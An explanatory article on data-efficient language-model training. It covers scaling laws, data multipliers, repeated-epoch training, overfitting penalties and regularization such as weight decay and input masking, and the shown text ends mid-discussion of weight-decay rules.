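# Data-efficient learning algorithms: how they get more from fewer examples, and how their progress compares with forecasts

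## What data efficiency means and how it is measured

One learning algorithm is more data-efficient than another if it reaches the same result with fewer training examples. For language models, the examples are text, and researchers study data efficiency because the computing power used in training grows far faster than the supply of text. A developer with spare computing power but too little text can train on the same documents repeatedly, train a larger model on them, or combine several models. To compare such methods, researchers usually express the gain from each as an amount of data.

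### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about 0.8 words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them.

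During training, a program computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is zero if the probability was 100 percent and about 3.0 if it was 5 percent. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and goes on to the next batch of text.

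Researchers measure a model's loss on text kept out of training, because a model can reach a low loss on its training text by memorizing it. The average loss on the held-out text is called the validation loss. It is measured in nats per token (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and lower is better. A seemingly small fall, from 3.40 to 3.05, means that the typical probability of the correct token rises from 3.3 to 4.7 percent.

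An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Extra epochs help at first but eventually do harm, because the model starts to overfit, or learn the accidents of its particular examples. Kim, Kotha and colleagues show this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using models with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens of web text. As they added epochs, the training loss kept falling, while the validation loss fell and then rose. With ordinary settings, the best result came at 8 epochs.

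### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This group at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The law takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

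L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, on the assumption that training uses each token once. The three terms add up three separate sources of error:

- E is the entropy of text, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
- A/N^α is the cost of having a finite model. It shrinks as parameters are added, at a speed that α sets.
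- B/D^β is the cost of having finite data: the model has seen only a sample of the language and has taken only so many training steps. The exponent β sets how fast more text reduces it.

Any loss above E is reducible. The constants come from fitting the formula to real training runs, but the first fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the law. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, compared with an original β of 0.285. β matters most for data efficiency because it determines how quickly loss falls as training data increases.

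Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. For each token, making a prediction takes 2 FLOPs per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections to the parameters takes about 4 more.

With a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must therefore train on less text. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used a similar number of FLOPs to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the model term is 0.050 for Gopher and 0.082 for Chinchilla, and the data term is 0.132 for Gopher and 0.075 for Chinchilla. The predicted losses are 2.00 and 1.97. Although these differ by less than 0.03, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

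Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law, where C is the computation budget, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split. At this optimum, α times the model term equals β times the data term. Since α and β are nearly equal, the two terms should be about the same size, as they are for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) extends the derivation to show that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which is nearly constant when α and β are close.

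Besiroglu and colleagues put that ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, though it is lower for higher-quality text. Ten times the computation then calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Before 2022, developers followed advice to use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Many developers now deliberately use well over 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. This further increases the demand for text.

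### Text and computation grow at different rates

In *Trends in AI* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. If developers kept the Chinchilla ratio, their training sets would have to grow by the square root of 5, or a factor of about 2.2 a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training sets actually grew at about that rate, by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024.

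The supply behaves quite differently. Villalobos and colleagues put the text on the indexed web in 2024 at about 510 trillion tokens, with a wide range of 130 to 2,100 trillion, and its growth at somewhere between 0 and 10 percent a year. Kim and colleagues work with 3 percent. Even at 10 percent, the ratio of text needed to text available doubles every year, so the uncertainty about the web's growth hardly changes the picture. (Estimates of when training sets catch up with the stock cluster around the late 2020s.)

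AI also writes some of the new text. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages and, in the July 2026 snapshot, on over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT.

The Chinchilla law is of little use once fresh text runs short. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical laws do not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones. Two billion new tokens and 200 million tokens used ten times both count as D = 2 billion. Researchers have fitted separate laws for repeated data, and they now count the unique tokens in the data set separately from the total processed in training. In data-constrained training, the unique count is fixed and computation is plentiful.

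### The data multiplier

The data multiplier is the number of times more unique data a stated baseline would need to match a new method's result. Kotha and Liang's *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) sets out a procedure for calculating it:

1. Choose a reference training method, the baseline.
2. Train with it on several amounts of data and fit a curve of loss against data.
3. Train with the new method on some amount D and record its loss.
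4. Find on the curve the amount D′ at which the baseline reaches that same loss.
5. Divide D′ by D.

Suppose a baseline reaches a loss of 3.40 on 100 million tokens and 3.05 on 1 billion. A new method that reaches 3.05 on 100 million tokens has a multiplier of 10, because the baseline needs 10 times as many tokens to reach the same loss.

Most results fall between measured points, so estimates of data efficiency depend on the shape of the curve. For a model of fixed size, the Chinchilla law reduces to a floor, which is the loss the baseline would approach with unlimited text, plus a reducible part that shrinks as D^−β, where D is the number of training tokens. The two points in the example fit such a curve almost exactly, with a floor of 2.70, β = 0.3, and a reducible part of 0.70 at 100 million tokens and 0.35 at 1 billion. If a method cuts the reducible part at 100 million tokens by 20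 percent, from 0.70 to 0.56, the loss drops from 3.40 to 3.26, or 4 percent. The baseline would need 2.1 times as much data to get the same drop, because D^−0.3 must fall to 0.8 of its value and 0.8^(−1/0.3) is about 2.1.

By the same arithmetic, a given drop in loss produces a larger data multiplier when the starting loss is lower. A drop of 0.14 from 3.05, instead of from 3.40, removes 40 percent of the reducible loss and is equivalent to using 5.5 times the data. A method that got below 2.70 would have no finite multiplier, because no amount of data would bring this baseline to that loss.

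The exponent matters as much as the loss, and published estimates of it differ. Kim and colleagues found exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for the best loss that each of their training recipes could reach. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis fitted 0.435 on another corpus in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). The table gives the multiplier for three cuts in reducible loss under different exponents.

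| Data exponent β | Cut of 10% | Cut of 20% | Cut of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (Kim and colleagues) | 1.55 | 2.53 | 18.0 |
| 0.30 (the example above) | 1.42 | 2.10 | 10.1 |
| 0.366 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 1.33 | 1.84 | 6.6 |
| 0.435 (Qin and colleagues) | 1.27 | 1.67 | 4.9 |

Halving the reducible loss is equivalent to using 5 or 18 times as much data, depending on the table row. The formula may explain part of this difference. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the two-variable Chinchilla formula fits its training runs worse than more flexible curves do, and that separate fits at each model size give exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6.

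Kim and colleagues' standard recipe reached a loss of 3.75 when trained on 200 million tokens, and they estimate that their best recipe would approach 3.17 with unlimited computation. This lowers the total loss by 15 percent and the reducible part, which is the loss above a floor of about 1.9, by 31 percent. At their exponents, the 31 percent reduction is equivalent to using roughly 5 times the data, close to their own figure of 5.17. They advise readers to treat such extrapolated limits as rough estimates. For a simpler recipe with a data multiplier of 2.29, the limit varied by up to 0.02 between random seeds, enough to change the multiplier by about 6 percent.

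A multiplier stays the same at every amount of data if the curves for the baseline and the new method have the same floor and the same exponent. Kim and colleagues found floors and exponents close enough to predict that their gains would persist at larger scale, but they had measured only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

### The baseline decides the number

The multiplier is a ratio, so a weak baseline inflates it. The same recipe is worth 5.17 times the data when compared with the standard recipe of Kim and colleagues, but a little over 2 times when compared with their improved single-model recipe.

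*q0* (2026) studies training for many epochs on 100 million tokens. It derives its data-efficiency multipliers by comparing average accuracy on three sets of test questions with a reference curve from nanochat, an open-source training recipe. The q0 method has a multiplier of 14.2, but the paper's own baseline already has one of 12.2, so the method improves on the baseline by a factor of only about 1.16. The curve is also nearly flat in this region, so the step from 12.2 to 14.2 corresponds to little more than one percentage point of accuracy.

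*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) counts "effective tokens", the amount of unique text that would give the same performance in a single epoch. A single pass is easier to beat than a baseline for which researchers have tuned the number of epochs. The paper also reports the recovery ratio, which measures how far a method closes the gap between repeating a small corpus and having enough fresh text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) instead reuses the reference curve of Kim and colleagues, so its results are easier to compare with theirs. Multipliers from papers with different baselines should not be ranked against each other.

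### Computation saved and data chosen

Compute efficiency means reaching the same result with fewer operations. When a model of fixed size is trained in a single pass, improving data efficiency also improves compute efficiency, since by the 6ND rule half the tokens means half the FLOPs. In other settings, one can improve while the other gets worse. Adopting Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters saved computation, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a compute multiplier for it, but Chinchilla used more than four times as much text as Gopher. Repeating a corpus 16 times can lower the loss without any new text, but it takes 16 times as much computation as one pass.

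Much of the well-known progress in training methods is in compute efficiency. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible, almost all the algorithmic gains are savings in FLOPs, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. A speedrun record does not show how well a method would do with a fixed corpus and unlimited training time.

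Finally, data selection improves the examples without changing the learning algorithm. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got the best model by discarding half of a web data set they had already deduplicated. The model needed fewer tokens, but someone still had to collect the discarded text, so selection is of limited help when raw text is scarce. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) calls token count an imperfect proxy for information and recommends that studies report their selection procedure along with the number of tokens. The cleanest test of a learning algorithm trains the baseline and the new method on exactly the same text.

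## Training repeatedly on the same text

The simplest way to use more computation on a fixed corpus is to train on it again. Before 2023, most developers of large language models made a single pass through their data, and some researchers advised against reusing any of it. Later experiments showed that models can learn much more from a text than they do in one pass. The first few extra passes help nearly as much as new text would, later ones help less, and eventually further passes make the model worse. The number of useful passes depends largely on how big the model is relative to the amount of text.

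### What each extra pass adds

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs. The baseline at each size was a curve of single-epoch runs on fresh text, as in the calculation of a data multiplier. If two passes over 1 billion tokens reach the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion fresh tokens, the second pass lowered the loss as much as another 0.9 billion fresh tokens would have, so each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

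In every setting, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. With more epochs, the average value of the repeats fell, and it fell fastest when models were trained on few tokens per parameter. At 5 training tokens per parameter (counting repeats), it dropped from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or below after eight, so some of those models ended no better than after a single pass. At 300 tokens per parameter, it dropped only to 0.65. Repeats were worth half as much as fresh text at four to five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs with 300.

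*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) argues that repeated passes over the same text eventually do harm because continued training, while still fitting the data, also amplifies noise specific to the data set, model or training order. The analysis uses a simplified model with as many parameters as training examples. Part of its error is common to all models trained on the same data and stays bounded, while the rest differs from model to model and grows with the square root of training time. In the paper's language-model experiments, on 10 million to 100 million tokens, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached the minimum sooner.

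The arrangement of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each chunk of text several times in a row, rather than once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is cut into tokens). Repetition also did more harm with code than with prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its best loss, while one trained on books had not got worse.

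Repeating a small part of the corpus many times can also harm a model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) always drew 10 percent of the training tokens from repeated documents, but varied how often each of those documents appeared. A moderate number of documents repeated a moderate number of times did more harm than many documents repeated a few times or very few repeated thousands of times. At the worst setting, somewhere above 100 repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition using 67 percent of the computation. This is probably because the model fits the repeated documents at the expense of everything else.

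### The effective-data formula

The first widely used law for repeated text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They kept the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant fitted to training runs.

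The formula assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the one before. The total is then a geometric series, U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …, which approaches U(1 + R*) with endless repetition, where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), which gives the formula above. A fit to 182 runs put R* at 15.39, which makes δ about 0.06, so each pass is worth about 94 percent of the one before.

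Training for four epochs on 100 million unique tokens repeats the text three times. Those repeats count as 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 2.73 passes over new text, so the 400 million tokens processed amount to 373 million effective tokens. Sixteen epochs process 1.6 billion tokens, which amount to 1.06 billion effective tokens. The second pass adds 97 million effective tokens, the fourth 85 million and the sixteenth 39 million. However long training continues, the effective total stays below 1.64 billion, about 16 times the original text.

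Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four epochs, or passes through the same text, is nearly as good as training on new data. They compared models of the same size that processed the same number of tokens, and so used equal computation, but some trained on fewer unique tokens. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5 percent higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. The researchers also gave models with 2.8 billion parameters 19 language tests, scored so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100. The average score was 20.9 with one epoch, 20.6 with four, 19.2 with 14 and 14.1 with 44. When the models trained on a noisier web corpus, the average fell from 19.4 with one epoch to 18.2 with four.

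These models all had about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the finding may not carry over to other ratios. Researchers disagree about how R* changes, though several now reject a single constant:

- Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, proved for linear regression, a much simpler learning problem, that the ceiling rises with the size of the data set. Their language-model runs, with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, showed the same trend.
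- Qin and colleagues found that a constant R* fits their runs about 40 percent worse than one that shrinks as models grow and as unique tokens per parameter increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants let repetition add at most about 8 times the original text for a model with 100 million parameters, and only about 2 times for one with 3 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million.
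- Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend in tokens per parameter, with repeats holding their value better as the ratio rises. They trace the conflict to method. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted law, and where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the fit becomes a large error in effective data.

The direct measurements are more convincing on this last point, because the trend disappeared when Chai and Xiong applied the indirect method to their own runs.

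### Loss that rises

A more basic flaw in the effective-data formula is that D′ can only grow as repeats are added, so the predicted loss can only fall or level off, whatever the value of R*. Real losses can turn upward. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than that single pass.

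Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly left most runs that overfit out of their fit, reasoning that a developer can stop training when the loss stops improving. That works during a run, but it helps less when someone must choose a model size and a number of epochs beforehand, because the formula makes configurations that will overfit look harmless.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token as fully fresh and then add a separate penalty for overfitting:

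L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law with U(1 + R) tokens, and the δ here is unrelated to the earlier one. With a single epoch, R is zero and the penalty vanishes. They fitted the law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text. The fitted exponents are δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.636. Doubling the number of repeats therefore multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, and doubling the model's size multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the unique text divides it by 1.8.

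The table applies both laws to 100 million unique tokens. The last three columns use the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted, for a model with 250 million parameters, a case within the range of their experiments.

| Epochs | Effective tokens, 2023 formula | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 1.89 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 197 million | 1.41 | 0.01 | 3.91 |
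| 4 | 373 million | 1.05 | 0.06 | 3.60 |
| 8 | 662 million | 0.78 | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 16 | 1,058 million | 0.58 | 0.87 | 3.95 |

The effective-data formula predicts that the ninth through sixteenth passes add almost 400 million tokens' worth of learning. The newer law predicts that they undo about half of the earlier gains, leaving the model slightly worse than it was after two passes.

The newer law also fits better, explaining 99 percent of the variance in loss across Lovelace and colleagues' runs on repeated text, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data approach. On the runs published with the 2023 paper, which were not used to design the penalty, the newer law explains 96 percent after refitting and the effective-data approach 87 percent. But the penalty cannot reproduce double descent, in which the loss rises and later falls again, and nobody has checked the exponents on frontier-sized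 models.

### Testing the advice

A law can fit past runs well and still give poor advice. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the unique text and the computation, solved each law for the model size and number of epochs with the lowest predicted loss, and trained those configurations. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens:

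| Computation (FLOPs) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1×10^19 | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1×10^19 | Additive penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2×10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2×10^19 | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2×10^19 | Additive penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

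At the larger budget, the first and last configurations differ by 0.14 nats per token. Doubling the computation while following either of the older laws would have produced a worse model. The extra computation helped only with the switch to a much larger model and three epochs.

The evidence from downstream tasks is weaker. The penalty law's choice had the best average over 19 tasks at both budgets, but its score was slightly worse at 2×10^19 FLOPs than at 1×10^19. Rerunning the 700-million-parameter model changed that average by 0.06 bits per byte, as much as the spread between the three laws. The same rerun changed perplexity by only 0.04, so the perplexity results are much more reliable.

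### More epochs or more parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to increase epochs somewhat faster than parameters. Their law discounts excess parameters the same way it discounts repeated tokens, but with a fitted constant of 5.3, compared with 15.4 for repeated tokens. The lower constant means that extra parameters lose value sooner, so a developer following the law builds a smaller model and trains it for longer.

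Lovelace and colleagues trace this to the Chinchilla constants that the 2023 paper started from. The paper had fitted them to data points from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and training code. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variance among the paper's own single-epoch runs, and refitting them to those runs raised the figure to 99 percent. The constant for excess parameters then rose from 5.3 to about 3,300. This practically removed the discount, which had mostly been compensating for a poor starting formula, and reversed the advice.

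This explains the disagreement between the formulas, but one direct experiment supports the older advice. Muennighoff and colleagues used 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3×10^21 FLOPs, and found that a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law prescribes, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss. That corpus is 50 times the size of the largest in the 2026 tests, so the best choice may well differ at that scale.

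Some of the confusion about the best number of epochs comes from differences in what studies hold fixed. Chai and Xiong gave models of different sizes the same 1 billion unique tokens, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed close to 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, so larger models needed fewer epochs only when the amount of text was fixed.

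The best split between model size and epochs also depends on how much computation is available. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit increases both together, each roughly with the square root of computation, up to 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 2.6×10^18 FLOPs. Beyond that point, the predicted loss gets worse for every split within the range they tested. The larger test by Lovelace and colleagues used almost eight times as much computation and made progress only with a model far outside that range. Together, the studies suggest increasing both parameters and epochs at first, then using larger models and fewer epochs.

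Even these gains stop as computation increases. With 3×10^19 FLOPs and the same 500 million tokens, the best split under the penalty law was 5 billion parameters and two epochs. A model trained this way had a perplexity of 18.16, worse than the 17.73 achieved with two-thirds of the computation.

### Weight decay makes repetition safer

All of these limits depend on how the model is trained. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its examples. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with weight decay of 1.0 instead of the standard 0.1. They compared the settings using a simpler penalty, P·R·N/U, whose single coefficient, P, measures how badly a model overfits. The higher weight decay reduced P by about 70 percent, from 0.0231 to 0.0071. Switching to a more heavily filtered corpus changed P by only 5 percent.

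The protection has a price. Stronger weight decay gives a higher loss when the model sees each token only once, and the fitted loss floor E rises with it:

| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient P | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Strong weight decay therefore helps only when there is so much computation, relative to the amount of text, that overfitting becomes the bigger problem. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted crossover between weight decay of 0.1 and 1.0 is at about 1×10^19 FLOPs, and the two settings did perform about equally well at that budget. At 3×10^19 FLOPs, the stronger setting made both the extra computation and the extra passes useful again. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs with weight decay of 1.0 reached a perplexity of 16.63, compared with 18.16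 for the best configuration at 0.1.

With less text, strong weight decay becomes the best choice at a smaller compute budget. For 100 million tokens, a setting of 3.0 becomes the best of the four at 3×10^18 FLOPs. For 200 million tokens, this takes 1.6×10^19 FLOPs, and for 400 million, 3.0 was never the best within the budgets studied. This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, who trained on 200 million tokens with ample computation and found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value.

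## Larger models with stronger regularization

Strong weight decay makes it safer to repeat training data, and it also lets researchers train models far larger than Chinchilla's ratio of one parameter per 20 tokens would suggest. On small fixed corpora, the best single models now have several parameters per token and perform about as well as conventionally trained models would with twice as much text. However, the gains from size alone run out quickly, and the recommendations for the largest models depend on a very long extrapolation.

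### Why an oversized model can still generalize

A model with 1.4 billion parameters can fit 200 million tokens of text in many ways. Some solutions make a separate adjustment for each passage, while others rely on patterns that recur across many passages, and these do better on new text. How badly a model overfits therefore depends on which kind of solution training finds, as well as on the number of parameters.

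Regularization favors the recurring patterns, as a simple regression problem shows. Suppose each training example has exactly one feature, each feature has its own weight w, and the model predicts that weight. If a feature appears in n examples whose average target is m, minimizing the squared error plus a penalty of λw² gives

w = m · n/(n + λ)

With λ = 10, a feature seen 1,000 times keeps 99 percent of the weight it would have without the penalty, and a feature seen once keeps 9 percent. The model can have millions of features that match one-off accidents because each one changes its predictions very little. But the penalty shrinks the weight of a true fact that appears only once just as much, so too strong a penalty also does harm.

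Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work on regression with more parameters than examples. This work predicts that loss falls steadily as a model grows, provided that each size uses its best regularization. *Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* reaches a related conclusion for training over many epochs. In its simplified model, extra epochs and parameters do not reliably help on their own, but regularization and averaging improve results by removing noise.

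### What weight decay and dropout do at each update

Weight decay began as a penalty on squared weights like the one above, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) recounts. AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, applies it as a separate shrinkage. Each update changes a parameter w to

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Here g is the correction computed from the current batch, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and the usual λ of 0.1, a parameter loses 0.01 percent of its value per step. If no batch pushed it back, it would halve in about 6,900 steps, or in about 220 with λ = 3.2. The shrinkage and the push balance at w = −g/λ, so a parameter can settle at a value other than zero only if the batches keep pushing it in the same direction. A pattern that recurs throughout the corpus provides that steady push, while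 an oddity of one document pushes only once per epoch.

At each update, dropout sets a random share p of the signals inside the network to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps their average size the same. The model then cannot depend on any one combination of signals, including combinations that identify a particular training passage. After training, all the signals stay on. Dropout and weight decay both helped the best models on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus that researchers used before web-scale training. Kim and colleagues argue for reviving such methods and tuned one of them, weight decay.

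### The best settings for 200 million tokens

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Kim and colleagues first built the strongest conventional baseline they could. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size and kept ordinary regularization. With this setup, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss only slightly, by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

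They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value of each setting depends on the others, so they kept searching until neither raising nor lowering any one setting improved the model. The table shows the final settings.

| Parameters | Standard learning rate | Standard epochs | Regularized learning rate | Regularized epochs | Regularized weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
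| 300 million | 0.001 | 8 | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 4 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.0003 | 4 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

The largest models needed 32 times the default weight decay of 0.1, which dates back to GPT-3 in 2020. The best learning rate for the 1.4-billion-parameter model also rose, so its parameters shrink about 100 times as fast as at the standard settings, by 0.32 percent per step at the peak learning rate instead of 0.003 percent. Strong regularization also allowed twice as many epochs at every model size.

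With these settings, loss fell at every increase in size. The fitted curve, with N in billions of parameters, is

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Doubling the model roughly halves the distance to 3.43. Under the Chinchilla law, whose exponent is about 0.35, halving the model-size term takes about seven times as many parameters. The largest model had 7 parameters per token, 140 times Chinchilla's ratio. It also trained for eight epochs, so it used about 1,100 times as much computation as a Chinchilla-style run on the same text.

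Accuracy on three sets of test questions also improved with model size, and Kim and colleagues did not look at those tests until they had chosen their recipes. But strong weight decay did not help when they took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

### Judging a recipe by its limit

Researchers usually compare training methods at equal computation. This is a poor test when computation is plentiful, because which method does better can depend on the amount used. Kim and colleagues instead compare the loss that each recipe approaches as its models grow without limit, called its asymptote. The regularized recipe's asymptote is 3.43. The standard recipe has no asymptote because its loss starts to rise as its models grow, so they use its lowest measured loss, 3.75.

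The comparison is thus between an extrapolation and a measurement, and the extrapolation rests on little data. A curve with three adjustable constants is fitted to four points, which leaves only one point to check the fit. The limit varies little between random seeds, but that doesn't test whether the curve keeps its shape at larger sizes.

The result depends little on extrapolating to the limit. By the fitted formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within about 0.04 of that limit. Without extrapolation, that model has a data multiplier of 2.09, compared with 2.29 at the limit. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and each time the standard recipe would have needed about twice the data to match the regularized one.

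### Hiding part of the input

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* confirms the value of strong weight decay and adds a second regularizer. Its researchers trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of web text. At 257 million parameters, joint tuning in the manner of Kim and colleagues cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. (Loss per token depends on how a program cuts text into tokens, so these figures should not be compared with the ones above.)

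The new method, masked-input regularization, trains the model on each passage and on a copy in which a blank marker replaces a random share of the tokens. The model predicts the next token in both, and training minimizes the loss on the original plus a weighted loss on the masked copy. Masking is meant to hide the details that let a model recognize a passage and reproduce the continuation from memory. A mathematical analysis of a toy problem supports this explanation and predicts that larger models will benefit more.

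Masking lowered the loss by an average of 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion, from 3.347 to 3.317. It helped at every size with each of five random seeds, and it helped on computer code with settings tuned only on web text. The gains were largest on tokens that followed confusing context, such as rare names, mixed scripts or broken words, though the tokens were often ordinary ones like "and" or a comma.

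This adds modestly to what weight decay achieves. With 200 million to 400 million unique tokens, the paper estimates that it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data, but it requires a second pass through the model on every batch. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also improved on six of eight downstream measures, including a 10.2-point gain on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test. That gain is surprisingly large for a 0.03 drop in loss and may be partly luck.

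### A scaling law that includes weight decay

Kim and colleagues searched for the best settings separately at each size, which is impractical for a very large model. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, describe a law that is meant to replace the search. The researchers, at the lab Q Labs, trained models of various sizes on fixed data sets for various numbers of epochs and fitted

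L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ(N/U^γ)^κ − [F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ)](1 − 1/M)^μ

N is the size of each model, U the number of unique tokens and M the number of models whose predictions are averaged. R here counts epochs, so R − 1 is the number of repeats. The other letters are fitted constants. The first four terms follow the law of Lovelace and colleagues. They represent irreducible loss, model size, tokens processed (with repeats counted in full) and the overfitting penalty. The last term, which is new, subtracts the gain from ensembling. This gain is zero for one model, because 1 − 1/M is then zero, and approaches a ceiling of F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) as M grows.

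The larger difference from earlier laws is the treatment of weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues fitted a separate law at each of several fixed strengths, whereas Vegesna and colleagues let the strength vary between runs. For each combination of amount of data, model size and number of epochs, they tried a grid of learning rates and weight decays and fitted a quadratic surface to find the best pair. They then fitted power laws through those best values. In the resulting rule, weight decay rises steeply with both the number of epochs and model size.

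Older rules can recommend weaker weight decay when data is repeated. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, discuss a proposal to hold B/(ηλD) constant, where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of tokens processed. This ratio is roughly the share of the training run over which weight decay erases an old update. With η and B fixed, doubling the number of epochs would double D and therefore halve λ. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best ratio follows a power law in tokens per parameter instead of staying constant. Neither rule distinguishes ten passes over 100 million tokens from one pass over a billion, although only the first run is at much risk of overfitting.

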